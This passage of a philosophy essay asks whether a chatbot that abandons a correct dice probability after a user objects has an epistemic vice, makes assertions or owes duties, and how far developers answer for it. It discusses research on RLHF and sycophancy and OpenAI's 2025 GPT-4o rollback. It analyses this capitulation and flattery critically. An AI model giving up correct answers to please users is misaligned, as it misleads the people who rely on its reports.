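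Arguably, the tutor also breaks a duty to himself. Many philosophers doubt that such duties exist. Vasanthakumar (2023), in *Other-Regarding Aspects of the Duty of Self-Respect*, traces much of this doubt to the worry that people could release themselves whenever they liked. Johnson, in *Self-Improvement*, argues that we do owe it to ourselves, and not to our families or communities, to make something of our lives. If he is right, the retired tutor may owe it to himself to stop giving in to strangers. But we can criticise the tutor without settling this, because his habit makes him worse at finding things out, which is enough for a vice on Cassam's account.

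Vasanthakumar also points out that when people let themselves down, others often feel let down too. The retired tutor's former pupils might be dismayed to learn how easily he changes his mind, and wonder which of his old answers to trust.

A tutor who gives way without reason usually harms himself less than his pupil, because he can redo the calculation and she may not know how. A chatbot that has conceded 4/6 can also carry the mistake into later calculations, but the user is the one who bets on the 44%.

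## Can an AI system have a vice or owe a duty, and who answers for the harm?

A tutor who wrongly tells a pupil "Sorry, you're right, it's 4/6" can later apologise for the mistake, but it isn't clear that a chatbot apologises when it produces the words of an apology. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out that moral agents use apologies to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, and they give reasons to doubt that chatbots are agents of the right kind. There is a similar doubt about whether the chatbot in the dice case can assert that the answer is 4/6. If it can't, it is hard to see how it could break a duty that comes with asserting things.

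### Does a chatbot assert anything?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function (roughly, the function of being true or informative) and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The second requirement follows from their view that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

A language model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement. It has learned to predict text, so the function of its outputs is to be likely continuations, and "You're right" is a likely reply to "No, it's 4/6." Developers can change this with fine-tuning, which is further training on particular kinds of reply. Butlin and Viebahn accept that models fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may meet the first requirement, but they think these models still fail the second.

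Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that sanction, as Butlin and Viebahn use the term, has three conditions: listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and human feedback during training may make some chatbots sensitive to it. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a chatbot has interests that a bad reputation could damage. To show that responding to complaints is different from being punished, they compare a chatbot to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaint button.

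Capitulation gives some reason to doubt that chatbots meet the sensitivity condition either. Feedback makes a system sensitive to its credibility only if people mark it down for false answers, but a user who has just insisted on 4/6 may well reward the system for agreeing. A system that learns from such users becomes sensitive to their approval and loses credibility with anyone who checks the calculation.

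The condition about interests is easier to dispute. A dying professor who no longer cares what anyone thinks of her can still assert that the chance is 52%. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that a loss of credibility can hurt the kind of being she is, even if it doesn't hurt her now. That seems fair, but then the requirement depends more on having interests at all than on anything that happens in the conversation. They suggest that a system with interests would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings, and a better score on a test of capitulation wouldn't be evidence of either.

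### What we would owe a cooperative chatbot

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same verdict by asking what people owe to chatbots. He uses "assertion" narrowly, to mean passing on knowledge by giving one's word as part of a joint inquiry, as people do when a conversation goes well.

On his account, cooperative speakers have "discursive respect" for their listeners. They are disposed to give proper weight to what the listener is trying to achieve in the conversation, and to act accordingly. If the listener wants to know the odds, a respectful speaker tries to get the odds right. This respect calls for respect in return, because a partner who benefits from it and gives nothing back isn't contributing a fair share to the joint project.

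So if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe it to them, and Almotahari thinks we plainly don't. Someone who walks away while you are mid-sentence owes you an apology or an explanation, but a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is replying owes it nothing. He concludes that chatbots have no discursive respect for us, can't be cooperative speakers, and therefore can't make assertions in his sense. People may still learn things from them, as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

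The browser tab example is convincing, but the inference from it is less so. Perhaps a chatbot is disposed to get things right for the user, and we owe it nothing in return because nothing we do can slight it. Almotahari himself suggests that people owe discursive respect to creatures whom disrespect can harm, for instance by making them feel small. If that vulnerability explains the obligation, its absence shows that we can't wrong the chatbot, but not obviously that the chatbot isn't trying to get things right.

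Almotahari would say that this hypothetical disposition isn't the one he means. He identifies discursive respect by its role in human conversation, where it helps explain how knowledge passes between people and also puts the listener under an obligation. A state that creates no obligation is therefore a different state, however similar it looks. This reply saves the argument but limits what a user can learn from it. By that definition, a chatbot that always stands by 52% and one that always gives it up both lack discursive respect, so the difference between them, which matters a great deal to the user, has to be a difference in reliability.

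Even so, his view implies that if the system never gave its word that the answer was 52%, it didn't break its word by taking the figure back. The user who felt let down would then have been mistaken about the kind of source they were dealing with, like someone who feels betrayed by a broken clock.

### Speakers by degrees

Williams and Bayne think that neither "yes" nor "no" is a satisfying answer to whether chatbots make assertions. Chatbots behave a good deal like people who make assertions. They defend their claims against challenges, explain their reasons, mostly avoid contradicting themselves from one moment to the next, and retract claims that turn out to be unsupported. They also switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and users worry about falsehoods when chatbots state facts but not when they tell stories.

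Williams and Bayne consider several objections to this. Chatbots may not understand their outputs, may lack beliefs and intentions, and may be poor at tracking what their listeners think. They reply that most of these abilities come in degrees. For example, researchers have found directions in the internal activity of some models that track whether a statement is true. The researchers could make a model treat a false statement as true by shifting its activity along those directions, which suggests that the model has something at least partly like belief.

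Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". A parent asks a toddler what she did today, and she says "zoo!" She is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo, but she may not fully grasp the word, the norms of telling people things, or what her parent already knows. Williams and Bayne claim that chatbots and toddlers both have some of the features of speakers who assert, or have them in a limited form, but not that chatbots are just like toddlers.

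Capitulation weakens the evidence that chatbots make assertions. A system that drops its answer of 52% after a bare objection fails to defend its claim, contradicts what it has just said and retracts an answer that nobody has shown to be unsupported. On this test, the more a chatbot capitulates, the less it resembles a speaker who makes assertions. A system could then escape the duty to stand by its answers by breaking that duty often enough, which is an odd result. This problem doesn't arise for a tutor who always backs down, since he clearly makes assertions and could do better.

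Suppose the dice answer was a proto-assertion, like a toddler saying "zoo!" when she actually went to the park. Her parent may correct her, and she may learn from it. But if a babysitter drives to the zoo because of this to look for a lost teddy bear, the toddler hasn't wronged the babysitter and can't owe anyone for the petrol. The babysitter should have asked an adult. Proto-assertion makes it reasonable to correct a chatbot and judge its replies by our norms, but it doesn't follow that anyone owes the user an apology.

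### Reasoning about a chatbot as if it were a witness

A similar debate concerns testimony. Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, which seems to exclude chatbots. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong, 2026) defends the idea of AI testimony and argues that it doesn't need a separate category of "quasi-testimony". *Can Machines Testify?* (Cummins, 2026), a student paper, argues that the human-centred conditions in existing definitions reflect an intuitive bias rather than anything testimony requires.

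Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new definitions help much. Calling a chatbot's answer "AI-testimony" doesn't help anyone decide when to believe it, and a definition can also exclude interesting cases. Ori Freiman's definition, for instance, covers only outputs that no human had a direct part in producing. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and submits it. The professor realises that a language model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student selected the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's definition.

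Bell's alternative is to reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. Scientists do something similar when they use one system as a model of another. Adapting an account by the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, Bell sets three conditions for carrying a conclusion over from the human to the machine:

1. The two resemble each other in ways we can observe, such as having a track record.
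2. In the human case, those features cause or ground the property we are interested in.
3. No known difference between the two would prevent the same connection from holding in the machine.

Bell's example is choosing between two AI systems in a field one doesn't know. We judge human experts by their past accuracy, signs of bias and whether other experts agree with them, because these are evidence of who is likely to be right. They are evidence in the same way for machines, so we can judge AI systems by the same method.

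The method also works for deciding how far a user should trust a concession. The earlier calculations about an adviser who concedes don't depend on the adviser's feelings or intentions, so they apply unchanged to a chatbot, whether or not a chatbot can testify.

The comparison with a human tutor works much less well for the question of what a chatbot owes its users. Bell lists several human features that have no counterpart in AI systems, including sincerity, practical vulnerability to the consequences of one's decisions, and the capacity to be a proper target of disappointment or resentment. These differences hardly affect whether an answer is reliable, but they are central to why a pupil may resent a tutor who lets her down and why the tutor's apology is worth having. By Bell's third condition, then, we can't infer that a chatbot owes the user a sound answer just because a tutor would.

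Duties can still serve as standards for how a system should behave. A developer might ask what a conscientious tutor would owe the user at each turn and train a system to act that way. The system would then do what the duty requires, though the user would have no claim against the system itself.

### Obsequious machines

A chatbot might have a vice even if it can't owe anyone anything. Turner and Eisikovits argue in a 2026 paper that AI sycophancy is an Aristotelian vice. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes obsequious people, who try to please everyone with no further aim, from flatterers, who please people to gain something from them.

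Accounts of Turner's view differ on how this applies to AI. According to the announcement of his talk for Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, AI sycophancy can take both forms. In *Philosophical analysis of sycophancy as artificial vice rooted in RLHF* (2026), a third-party summary of the paper, the AI system is obsequious and the companies that profit from it are the flatterers. The second account fits the dice case better, because the system gains nothing by agreeing to 4/6, while its developer may gain a returning customer.

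Whether the system's obsequiousness is a vice depends on the sense of the word. Aristotle thinks people form their characters through their own repeated choices, and he holds them partly responsible for the result. If a vice requires that history, a chatbot has no vices. But he also uses the word for virtue, or excellence, more loosely, for whatever makes a thing, such as an eye or a horse, do its work well. In this sense, a chatbot whose work is to give true answers is defective if it abandons them for no reason, just as a thermometer is defective if it reads two degrees too high.

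Under Cassam's criticism requirement, a trait is an epistemic vice only if it reflects badly on someone as a thinker. A defective thermometer doesn't meet this requirement, because people who call it bad don't think less of it.

The best case for saying that chatbots can have vices comes from Cassam, who criticises a young man whom the Taliban indoctrinated, even though the man didn't choose his indoctrination. A chatbot didn't choose its training either, so lack of control doesn't rule out a vice. Capitulation is also a fault in how the chatbot handles reasons, which makes it more like dogmatism than insomnia.

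But the young man has convictions that he acts on and would defend, so he is someone who can be criticized. Whether the chatbot is too is in dispute. The evidence that models represent truth internally gives some support to the idea that the chatbot is a limited kind of thinker, and that evidence may get stronger. For now, criticizing it seems to work more like the thermometer's button. A user can tell a system to redo the calculation before it concedes, and this may help, but in a new conversation the system will usually be as ready to give way as before.

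Capitulation in a chatbot obstructs knowledge as an epistemic vice does, but it does not clearly meet the criticism requirement. An obstructivist who wants to call it a vice in the full sense has to show that a chatbot is a thinker on whom a trait can reflect badly, or drop the requirement for machines. If the requirement is dropped, a faulty thermometer would also count as having a vice.

### A vice made of votes

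In *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, a talk to the Australasian Association of Philosophy, Humphreys (2025) asks whether combining many people's preferences during training can produce a kind of collective epistemic vice. Humphreys does not treat language models as agents, but asks whether the resulting trait could still count as a "non-agential" vice of the AI system.

The suggestion is easier to assess with an example. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce replies that score well with this second model. Suppose that in disputes like the one about the die, the only possible replies are to stand firm or to concede, and raters prefer the concession 60% of the time. In a standard version of the method, training changes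 the odds that the chatbot concedes:

new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^k

Here k reflects how strongly the training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If the chatbot starts at even odds of conceding and k is 1, it concedes 60% of the time after training, as often as the raters preferred concession. If k is 10, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, and the chatbot concedes about 98% of the time.

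So none of the people who helped produce the trait need have it themselves. A rater might prefer the concession because it sounds kinder, or because she can't tell which answer is right and the user seems sure. None of the raters would give way 98% of the time if they answered the user themselves. The result seems collective, since it depends on everyone's choices and on the procedure that combines them.

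Cassam's requirement that a vice reflect badly on whoever has it is again the obstacle. The raters may deserve a little criticism for rewarding replies they hadn't checked, but they didn't build a system that almost always gives in. The trait can't reflect badly on the total of their votes either, because that total isn't a thinker. The most natural people to criticize are those who asked raters to judge answers they couldn't check and then trained the system hard on the results. If they did so carelessly, the vice is their own ordinary carelessness. "Non-agential vice" may still be a useful name for what they produced, as long as nobody takes it to mean that no agent is at fault.

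The votes also can't fully explain capitulation. Experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest that developers may have to correct a general tendency to accept claims as well as a learned tendency to please users.

### Does training create the disposition?

Experiments that change only the training give better evidence than arguments about what raters probably prefer. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, trained five language models to sound warmer. The warmer models made more factual errors and agreed with users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained the same way to sound colder didn't deteriorate like this, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result. The warmer models seem to have learned to agree with falsehoods along with the warmer tone, although nobody had rewarded them for it.

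On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update. On 2 May, it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its checks before release included no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it.

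This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it concerns flattery and validation more than abandoned answers. It still bears on responsibility, because the model's disposition changed after the developer changed its training, and the developer was able to reverse it within days. The developer also had a warning, although a vague one.

### Who answers to the user?

One possible answer is that the company was the speaker. Philip Nickel, whom Williams and Bayne discuss, compares artificial speech to the words of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The girl speaks, but the request is her father's. On this view, OpenAI or Anthropic told the user that the chance was 4/6.

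Williams and Bayne object that in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, no one is in the father's position. Nobody at the company decided to tell this user anything about a die, and the company would deny that the answer is 4/6. The account works better if an organisation adopts the system's outputs as its own, as a police department does when it lets an AI system issue traffic fines. A bank that tells customers to rely on its chatbot for interest rates does much the same. If the chatbot quotes the right rate and then abandons it because a customer objects, the bank seems to have retracted its own statement.

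Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that most conversations with chatbots leave a responsibility gap. Someone who makes a claim owes it to the listener that the claim is true, so a listener who gets a false answer wants a particular someone to hold to account. The chatbot doesn't seem able to fill that role, and the company doesn't fill it either, since it can't predict or control each sentence. Löhr imagines a future Amazon Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. If it wrongly reports that the sun is shining, the owner can't sensibly resent Amazon. Amazon becomes responsible only if the errors persist after the system should have learned better, and then for selling a defective product. Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to include chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots don't really speak.

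Löhr's example makes the gap look wider than it is for capitulation. He describes a single mistake about the weather by a system still adjusting to its owner, whereas capitulation is a general disposition that a system usually has when it leaves the developer, who can measure it beforehand. Suppose a system gives up a correct answer after 13% of false counter-claims, the lowest rate in the study of agentic scaffolding described earlier. The developer can't know which users will lose a correct answer, but it can predict that this will happen after about 130,000 of every million such objections. Such a predictable failure looks like a defect by Löhr's own standard.

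A developer's duty to its users is more like a manufacturer's duty to its customers than a tutor's duty to his pupil. If a bathroom scale took five pounds off the reading whenever the person standing on it frowned, the manufacturer would owe its customers an explanation, a repair and probably their money back, even though it hadn't told anyone what they weighed and didn't know who was frowning. Saying that the scale was only responding to them would be a poor excuse. The developer's duty requires it to test for capitulation, warn people about what it finds and fix what it reasonably can.

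A developer can meet its duty even if its system sometimes gives way when it shouldn't. When Ma and colleagues trained a model to resist pressure, it also became worse at accepting good evidence, so a developer that took such training too far would harm the users who were right. Its duty also depends on what it could have known at the time. In early 2025, OpenAI could say that it wasn't yet testing for the problem. That excuse is much weaker now that dozens of tests have been published.

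Commercial incentives make the matter more serious. Cheng and colleagues warn that because users prefer and trust sycophantic replies, developers have a reason to leave sycophancy in place. A company that overlooks capitulation is negligent, but one that has measured it, knows that it misleads people and keeps it because they come back comes close to being Aristotle's flatterer, and we can readily criticise its managers for that. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists financial harm, medical harm and worsened mental health among the documented effects of sycophancy.

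Others may share the responsibility. Naveed and Fain made the same model far more or far less likely to give way by changing only its instructions. A business that tells its chatbot to keep customers happy no matter what answers for much of the resulting harm, even though it didn't train the model.

The user still lacks the personal apology that a tutor could give. If the user points out the double counting, the system can correct its answer, which is worth having. The company can apologise for selling a system that gives way, but it usually won't know that this user believed 4/6 for a week. Löhr is right that something is missing here, but broadening the word "responsibility" to cover the chatbot wouldn't supply it, because a user who wanted someone to feel sorry would still have only the system's statement that it was sorry.

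### What developers ask of their systems

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a section against sycophancy. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asks the assistant not to change its stance solely to agree with the user, and to keep the factual content of an answer the same however the user phrases the question. The first is close to a rule against capitulation. OpenAI bases the section on the user's trust and on the assistant's purpose of helping people rather than flattering them. This reasoning describes a job and the conduct it requires, and someone could follow the rules without having any particular character.

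Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character. Anthropic wants honesty to be part of Claude's character as well as its role, and it asks Claude to be tactful without being dishonest. It also discourages deliberate vagueness, which philosophers and developers sometimes call epistemic cowardice when it is meant to placate someone or avoid controversy. An example would be a system saying "You may be right, I'm not certain" when it had just calculated 52%.

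The constitution also contains something like duties to users. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but Anthropic doesn't allow them to turn it against users, for instance by having it deceive them in ways that damage their interests. The constitution therefore covers both character and obligations to users, while the Model Spec's rule on sycophancy is mainly about conduct.

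A company's rule that its system should be honest doesn't show that the system has a character or can owe anyone honesty. But the company wrote the rule, and a company can have duties. A user whose chatbot has agreed to 4/6 can point to the published rule and ask the developer how often its systems break it.
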